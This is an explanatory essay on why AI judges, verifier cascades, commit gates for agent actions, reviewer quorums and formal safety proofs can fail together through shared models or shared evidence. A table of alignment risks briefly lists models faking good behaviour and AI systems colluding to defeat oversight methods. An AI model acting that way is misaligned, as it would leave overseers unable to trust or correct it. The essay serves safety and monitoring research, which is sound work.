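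Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, separated the effect of weak members from that of similar errors. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three attempts by the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage was smaller on a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike. Adding different models seems to help when they are about as good as the ones already there.

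### What an average correlation leaves out

Chen's main argument is that the average correlation between pairs of models cannot reveal how often all of them fail together. A small example makes this clear. Three models answer four questions, and each gets two of them wrong:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | All three wrong | None wrong |
| Question 2 | Only A wrong | A and B wrong |
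| Question 3 | Only B wrong | A and C wrong |
| Question 4 | Only C wrong | B and C wrong |

In both panels, any two models are wrong together on one question in four, as they would be if they erred independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore zero, and the formula gives each panel three effective votes. But the majority is wrong on one question in the first panel, where all three models miss it, and on three questions in the second, where two models miss each one.

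A method that chooses one of several models' answers, whether by voting or by picking the model that seems best suited to the question, cannot succeed when every model is wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), so no such method could have scored above 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but Chen found a similar excess in programming problems. The excess suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a common reason that the pairwise correlations do not capture.

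The effective number of votes can also stay almost the same when a panel improves. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the code. This raised accuracy by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions that one vote could change, but hardly changed the effective number of votes.

### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs would predict. This explanation makes little difference to a panel's reliability, since a shared failure can make the panel's vote wrong whatever its cause. It does affect the remedy, because choosing different existing models would help little with a question that they all get wrong. Another possibility is that the answer key is wrong and the models agree because they are right. In that case,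 the measured correlation would overstate the danger.

Goel and colleagues found that better models are more alike, and they checked whether question difficulty explained this. They sorted questions by the share of models that answered correctly, then measured similarity at each level. Similarity stayed about the same across levels, rising slightly on the hardest questions, which is good evidence that hard questions alone do not produce the trend. However, they defined difficulty by the models' own failures, so a question that is easy for people but misleads most models would count as hard.

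Their check also doesn't account for faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same true answer and be marked wrong together, while weaker models' answers will vary more. Faulty keys could therefore make better models look more alike even if their real mistakes were independent.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) identified seven questions in MMLU-Pro, one of the tests that Goel and colleagues used, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous disagreement with a key is therefore a good reason to check it. But Bradley considered these questions exceptional. All 37 models missed 160 questions, and on most of these they agreed only partly on a wrong answer, though still more than chance would predict. Among the ten hardest Colombian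 questions, one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and two asked about a government resolution that the models had not received.

Kohli's test of difficulty is stronger in one respect, because it measures difficulty by disagreement among people instead of failures by models. Kohli divided the items into three levels of human disagreement and simulated judges who erred independently within each level. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges. With ten levels it explained 13.5%, and up to about a third in the other data sets. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

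The human labels are still open to dispute. When people split almost evenly, the most common label may reflect a preference rather than the correct answer. Kohli's judges also chose "contradiction" too often, which accounted for half of the confusions on the items that all nine missed. They may have applied a looser definition of contradiction than the people did. That would still be a shared error for someone trying to predict human labels, but it would be a different problem from all nine judges getting a fact wrong.

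Kohli reports that panels of people had four to six effective votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison probably favours people, because their own majority set the answer key. The calculation also drew each person's label independently from the mix of labels recorded for that item, which left out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across many items.

The format of a test can also hide shared failures. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions twice. With multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model missed the same 10 questions (12.7%). When a large group of models guesses among four options, at least one will usually guess right, so multiple-choice tests tend to understate how often the whole group lacks the answer. However, AI judges marked the free-text answers and may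 have made some errors.

Difficult items and faulty answer keys therefore explain some of the correlation between the judges' errors, but probably not most of it, given Kohli's results on easy items.

### Why repeated checks reach a ceiling

Many AI systems use judges one after another instead of taking a vote, and release an answer only if every judge accepts it. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) calculates how much this helps when the judges share blind spots. In Han's example, half of the answers are right before any checking. A judge accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones.

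| Checks passed | Answers that are right, if checks err independently | Answers that are right, if some errors are harder to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check performs equally well in both columns. It removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the second check faces a harder set. The wrong answers that reach the fifth check have already passed four, and a similar checker will probably accept them too. After five checks, the failure rate is 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent.

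If some errors fool the checkers every time, there is a ceiling. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and 50 of the wrong ones always pass. For the average acceptance rate to be 30%, each check must accept about 22% of the other 450. The number of wrong answers then falls from 500 to 150, 72 and 55 over three checks, but never below 50. However many checks one adds, no more than 500 out of 550 accepted answers (90.9%) will be right. In general, if a share p of answers is right at the start and a share b of the wrong ones always passes, the ceiling is

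p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

More checks can make the results worse if the checkers sometimes reject right answers. Han gives an example in which a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. Some wrong answers in this example pass almost every time, but few right answers are conventional enough to do so. After many checks, those wrong answers make up a growing share of what is left.

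Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The theory also treats the checkers as interchangeable, which fits repeated calls to one model better than a mixed panel. Developers could measure the correlation for a real system by showing the checker each of the generator's own wrong answers twice. Finding the ceiling would take many more repetitions, because with only five verdicts per answer, an error that always passes looks much like one that passes 97% of the time.

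Some evidence suggests that models are bad at catching their own errors. Han cites tests by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of their own mistakes, although they caught the same mistakes when they came from an outside source. A shared lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the same model did both tasks. Presenting work to a checker as somebody else's might therefore help it catch some of the errors it would otherwise miss, with little effort. Cognition does something similar by starting its reviewer without the coding agent's history. This would not help with errors that come from the model's training.

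Han recommends using a different kind of model or a different source of evidence once the correlation is high. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly looks for cases where a panel's judges are likely to accept the same false claim, and sends those claims to be checked against evidence.

### Whether safety methods would fail together

Developers also combine methods for making AI systems safe, a strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this strategy depends on the methods failing independently. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the risk of disaster is one in ten billion when their failures are independent and 10% when they always fail together.

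Dung and Mai considered seven methods and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each one. The table covers five of the methods:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong:** a weaker supervisor labels examples for a stronger model, as in Goel and colleagues' experiment.
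- **Debate:** two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity linked to a trait such as honesty and adjust it.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to pay the cost of safety | – | – | – | Unclear | – |
| AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – |
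| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | – | At risk |
| AI systems collude | – | At risk | At risk | At risk | – |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | – |
| Good behaviour does not carry over to new situations | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

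The first three methods require few resources and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them may give much less protection than you would expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering cover each other's weaknesses much better, and only the last condition threatens both.

The other two methods are Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people repeatedly break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Dung and Mai think both avoid many of the shared conditions but would perform much worse or require much more human labour. But their assessment of iterated amplification is inconsistent. In their summary table, they list it as free of the risks from deception and collusion, while in their discussion they say it may be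 prone to both.

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements. Counting conditions gives rare ones the same weight as likely ones. Two methods at risk under the same condition may not both fail when it occurs. The case for pairing debate with representation engineering assumes that either could keep a system safe if the other failed, but nobody had yet built debate into a leading model when Dung and Mai wrote.

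Researchers can test some of these overlaps directly. Goel and colleagues give the example of "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two methods change how a model functions in much the same way.

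## Checking an agent's action: a second model or a second source

A model that checks an agent's work may repeat the agent's mistake because the two models are alike, as in the panels of judges, or because both rely on the same faulty evidence. In March 2026, Amazon confirmed that faulty evidence had contributed to a problem on its shopping site. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

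*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. Amazon has not said which incident involved the wiki, so the six-hour outage may have had another cause. The company calls the cause a user error that its systems allowed to spread too widely. It also disputes a Financial Times report that linked AI-assisted changes to a series of incidents, and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

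Neither Amazon nor Roytburg describes any check on the advice. A second AI model that searched the same wiki might well have given the same answer, whereas checking the system's current state might have exposed the error. An experiment from September 2026 compares these two kinds of check.

### Two models and one stale record

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines commit gates, programs that stand between an agent and the system it is trying to change. A gate can carry out the agent's action, block it or pass the decision to a person. The researchers built VP-CONTROL, a test with 2,880 simulated situations in which an agent might restart a job, change someone's access rights or delete files.

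In one example, an agent wants to change a database's schema (the definition of its tables and columns) from version 4 to version 5. The new version must be compatible with the old one, and someone must have approved the change. Suppose that a manager approves it and later withdraws the approval, but the copy of the records that the agent reads is out of date:

1. The agent sees the old approval and proposes the change.
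2. A checking model looks up the approval through a second interface. This interface draws on the same outdated data, so the model accepts the proposal.
3. A different checking model uses the second interface too, and also accepts.
4. An automatic check confirms that the versions are compatible and that nobody has already made the change. It does not cover approval, so it passes.

Both models read the record correctly, but the unsafe change still goes ahead because the record doesn't show that the manager withdrew the approval. Only checking a separately updated copy would reveal the withdrawal.

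To compare the two remedies, Zheng and colleagues gave every proposal exactly two checks and let it through only if it passed both. A small model, Qwen3-4B, always made the first check through the second interface. For the second check, they used either the same model or Phi-4-mini, and either the same interface or the separate copy. The table shows how many of 849 unsafe proposals passed both checks.

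| Second check | Same source | Separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by 40.9 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by 11.3. Repeating the same check added almost no protection beyond Qwen3-4B's first check, which passed 75.0% of the unsafe proposals on its own. A single check by Qwen3-4B against the separate copy passed 37.3%, so that check provided most of the protection shown in the top right of the table.

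The second model, Phi-4-mini, helped partly because it was stricter. When both models used the shared source, Phi-4-mini wrongly rejected 31.4% of safe proposals, compared with 12.1% for Qwen3-4B. A checker that rejected proposals at random would also stop some unsafe ones. With a separate source already in use, adding Phi-4-mini lowered unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all proposals, but also lowered the share of tasks completed safely from 45.3% to 27.5%.

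Both models also rejected more safe proposals when they read the separate copy. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy still rose, from 60.1% to 68.7%. Phi-4-mini's stayed at about 54%, so the separate copy mainly made it stricter.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple rule-based agents and checkers, and made the checkers' own errors independent by design. Even with this independence, two different checkers passed 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, compared with 22.8% when one used the separate copy. This is good evidence that the shared source itself caused most of the failures.

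### Where a second source did not help

The benefit depended heavily on what had gone wrong. The table shows the unsafe approvals when the two checks used different models.

| Fault | Shared source | Separate source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own record was stale | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| The second interface was stale too | 81.7% | 7.3% |
| Only part of an update had arrived | 61.5% | 9.5% |
| It was unclear whether an earlier action had worked | 86.2% | 55.0% |
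| Every source was degraded | 75.3% | 41.4% |

When every source was degraded, a second source helped Qwen3-4B very little. Two checks by that model passed 87.4% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source and 80.5% when they used separate ones. The mixed pair passed 41.4%, probably largely because Phi-4-mini tends to reject proposals.

The researchers constructed these faults and gave each kind about equal weight, so the overall gain of 40.9 points applies to that mixture. In a company whose records seldom go stale, reasoning mistakes would cause a larger share of the errors, and a second model might help more than a second source.

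A test on financial questions did not reproduce the source effect. Zheng and colleagues took 240 questions about tables of figures and corrupted some of the tables. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read a correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, right or wrong. The agent also got 43.3% of its answers wrong when the tables were intact, so many of its mistakes did not come from the source. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a separate source helps only if the checker is competent enough to use it.

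All the models were small enough to run on one laptop, with about 4 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Stronger models would probably make better use of good evidence. They still could not detect a withdrawn approval that was missing from the record, so the advantage of a separate source might be larger for them in cases like the schema change.

Showing the agent better evidence was not enough to replace the gate. The researchers gave agents one chance to reconsider 192 unsafe proposals. After the agents looked at the shared source, 92.2% of the proposals were still unsafe, compared with 69.8% after they looked at the separate copy.

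Zheng and colleagues also built a controller that chose which checks to run, using signs such as the age of the record and the apparent health of each source. It let through unsafe actions in 1.9% of cases and passed 31.4% of decisions to a person. But they had trained it on the same kinds of fault they tested it on. When they left one kind out of training, the rate of unsafe actions rose as high as 26%.

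### Checking inside the database transaction

A correct check can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. Suppose a gate confirms an approval, the manager withdraws it a second later, and the agent changes the schema a second after that. The change would be unauthorised even if two models had correctly confirmed the approval from two accurate sources before the manager withdrew it.

A database can close this gap with a transaction, a group of steps carried out as a unit. If the gate locks out other writers at the start of the transaction and holds the lock until it has read the conditions and made the change, nobody can alter the conditions in between. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a real database with 216 trials for each gate. Their partial check covered technical conditions and duplicates but not approval, while the full check covered every condition for the action.

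| Gate | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two models, shared source | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one with a separate source | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Partial check before the transaction | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Partial check inside the transaction | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Two models with a separate source, then the partial check inside the transaction | 2.8% | 41.2% |
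| Full check inside the transaction | 0% | 81.0% |

In 36 of the trials, the researchers made another program change the database just after the gate's last check. Every gate that relied only on models then let through the same 12 unsafe actions. These were the only failures of the two models with a separate source (12 of 216, or 5.6%). Moving the partial check inside the transaction cut unsafe actions in these trials from 16 to 9, and all 9 broke conditions that the check did not cover.

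The full check let nothing unsafe through in 216 trials, though the true rate of unsafe approvals could still be as high as 1.4%. It took milliseconds, while a pair of models took about six seconds. It did best because it read the official record at the moment of the change and applied an exact rule, so it didn't rely on a copy that might be stale or on a model's judgment of the evidence.

The trials show that late changes can defeat a check, but not how often they would, because the researchers forced the changes. The difference between the shared and separate sources was also not statistically significant in this smaller test, partly because Phi-4-mini rejected nearly every schema change no matter what it read.

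A full check works only if developers can write the whole condition as a test on the data. They can test whether the database contains a valid approval, but not whether the change is a good idea. The check also assumes that the official record is right. If a manager withdraws approval by phone and nobody updates the database, every transaction will still pass. In those cases a gate needs other evidence, and its designer has to work out how much of that evidence is independent.

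### The fewest faults that could approve an action

Long-standing voting protocols in computer science are designed for groups of machines in which some members may break down or lie. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that these protocols assume the other members judge each proposal correctly. AI reviewers may follow every rule of the protocol and still approve the same bad action because they share a model, a tool or a piece of evidence.

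Their later paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), offers a way to measure this weakness. A root fault is an original failure, such as a stale data feed, that can affect everything downstream of it. The paper's measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of root faults that could together affect enough reviewers to approve an action. An error confined to one reviewer also counts as a root fault.

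Suppose five reviewers, A to E, vote on whether to delete a copy of a database, and three approvals are enough. A, B and C all rely on one feed that measures how busy the database is, while D and E each have a source of their own. If the feed wrongly reports that nobody is using the database, it could mislead A, B and C, whose three votes are enough to delete the copy even if D and E object. The cut is therefore 1, even though there are five votes.

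Adding two more reviewers, F and G, with two more sources doesn't raise the cut above 1 if three approvals are still enough. A, B and C can still approve the deletion by themselves, and one fault can still mislead all three. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers never raises the cut if the threshold stays the same. New reviewers create more groups that can approve an action, but every group that could already approve it still can, so any set of faults that could mislead that group still can too.

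Adding reviewers can even lower the cut. If only A and B had used the feed, a wrong approval would have needed a second fault to mislead one of the others, so the cut would have been 2. Adding another reviewer who used the feed would have reduced it to 1. With a fixed approval threshold, adding reviewers makes wrong approvals more likely even when they share no sources. If three approvals are enough and each reviewer independently approves a bad action 10% of the time, a bad action will pass 0.86% of the time with five reviewers and 2.6% of the time with seven.

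| Arrangement | Structural epistemic cut |
|---|---|
| Three of five must approve, and three use one feed | 1 |
| Two reviewers with their own sources join, and three approvals are still enough | 1 |
| The same two join, and the threshold rises to four | 2 |
| The original five must all approve | 3 |
| Three of five must approve, and all five have separate sources | 3 |

Raising the approval threshold catches more errors, but it also makes it easier for a few mistaken reviewers to block a good action. Giving reviewers separate sources catches more errors without this drawback, although somebody has to find and maintain those sources.

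The cut can expose a weakness before anything has gone wrong, because calculating it requires only a map of what each reviewer depends on. The effective number of votes, by contrast, requires records of how often reviewers have failed together. But the map shows only what a fault could reach, not how likely the fault is. A team with one very reliable feed may be safer than a team with three separate feeds that often fail, even though the first team's cut is lower. He and Yu therefore warn against reading the cut as a probability of safety.

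### What the map has to include

Determining the cut correctly requires knowing where the evidence comes from. He and Yu give the example of two reviewers who must both approve an action and who request data through different interfaces. The cut appears to be 2, but it is 1 if both interfaces draw on the same database. Discovering a shared origin can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so an incomplete record of these origins tends to make a team look safer than it is.

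He and Yu therefore recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. This cautious rule could make almost every team look weak when records are poor, and the agents in the shared-memory experiment often failed to record where their claims came from. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying the lineage themselves.

The map should include models too. Suppose three copies of one model each read a different source, and an action needs two approvals. If the map includes only faults in the evidence, the cut is 2. If it also includes a flaw in the model, the cut falls to 1, because that flaw could cause all three copies to err.

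In a simulation that left out such flaws, He and Yu compared four teams. With a faulty shared source, a team approved unsafe actions about 97% of the time, whether its members had the same model label or three different ones. With separate sources, the figure was 6.7%, regardless of the labels. This result follows from how they programmed the simulated reviewers, so it is not evidence that real model diversity is useless. They have published 120 tasks for testing real models but no results from them. For now, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which a second model helped somewhat, is better evidence.

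Separate sources also made a fault easier to notice in the simulation, as in the earlier example of five agents. When one source was faulty, reviewers with separate sources disagreed in 90.8% of cases, while reviewers who shared the faulty source disagreed in 25.8%.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies similar reasoning to audits of AI agents. It grades an audit separately on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. An audit by an outside firm could therefore get a poor grade if the firm's auditing agent used the same model as the agent under audit, or if it relied on logs that the audited agent could edit.

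Ghanem and Al-Bander add that evidence can be authentic but incomplete. A tamper-proof record of half a page would have perfect lineage but could still mislead every reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 web addresses whose keepers had to exclude 82 because the readings might have been partial. In 74 of these, the reading stopped exactly at the software's size limit.

### Proofs that depend on a world model

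Instead of asking reviewers to vote, developers could try to prove that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

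A proof can cover every situation in a world model, including those that nobody tests, but it inherits any errors in that model. If Ariane 5's engineers had used a world model based on Ariane 4's flight path, they could have proved that the fatal number in the guidance software would always fit into 16 bits. The proof would have been valid and would have passed any recheck, but the rocket would still have failed because it flew a different path. Rechecking the proof is like asking a second model to read the same record, whereas comparing the world model with Ariane 5's trajectory would have brought in a second source.

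Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have understood such practical limits for decades, and that readers should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

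### Several models and cautious bounds

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied, among other things, that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000. Someone still has to estimate ε from evidence outside the proof.

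Verifiers can also use several world models and require the system to be safe under all of them. This helps if the models make different mistakes. But if developers build the models from the same data, or leave the same factor out of all of them, the system could pass under every model and still be unsafe.

Another approach is to make the model deliberately cautious, so that it allows more outcomes than will really occur. For example, a model for a self-driving car can allow every movement a pedestrian could physically make, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe for all of them. The guarantee no longer depends on predicting what pedestrians will do, but a car that prepared for everything might hardly move. Listing everything people might do when an AI system talks to them is also much harder. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could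 produce a cautious model of human psychology that was sure to leave nothing out.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a cautious bound on the risk of harm from an action. The method starts with a collection of theories about the world and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. The safety check then uses the theories that remain plausible and gives weight to those that predict the most harm.

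For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and under them the risk of harm from an action is 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%, respectively. The probability-weighted average risk is about 1.2%. If all three theories count as plausible, the cautious bound is 20%, so a system with a 2% limit would block the action even though the average risk is below that limit.

The paper proves that if the threshold for plausibility is low enough, the true theory will very probably stay among the plausible ones however much evidence arrives. The bound then holds whichever plausible theory is true, which protects against choosing the wrong theory from the collection. But the proof assumes that the true theory was in the collection at the start. If all the theories omit the same danger, even the highest of their estimates may be far too low.

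Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Ariane 5 supports this argument, because the source code did not record why the developers had left the number unprotected. If they had written the expected flight path into a formal model, a reviewer could have compared it with the actual path. Software could also compare the model with new observations while the system runs, adding separate evidence after the proof is complete.

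Their remaining reply is less convincing. They argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, it must also be possible to build accurate enough world models. That may be true, but such a model might be too complex for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may be harder to understand, particularly models of human behaviour.

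### Where the work on guaranteed safety stands

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025) listed world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but described them as still hard to build. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has supported this work through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme's aims were to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

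ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme has since dropped its plans to fund specialised AI systems because general ones were improving faster than expected. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme's first applications will be in cybersecurity, where the thing to model is mostly software, which is much easier to describe exactly than an economy or a person.

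One of the planned tools is a shared database in which many AI agents would store models, specifications and proofs. It could require a proof before accepting a new entry, so every stored theorem would follow from the database's axioms, the statements it takes as given. This admission policy would be much stricter than any in the shared-memory experiment. But if an axiom described the world wrongly, agents could derive any number of false conclusions from it, each with a valid proof.

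Ammann recognises this risk, noting that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore plans tools to help people audit those assumptions, as well as monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. Ammann suggests that in fields where causes are uncertain, such as climate science and epidemiology, verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. Scientists would then have to test the models against measurements.
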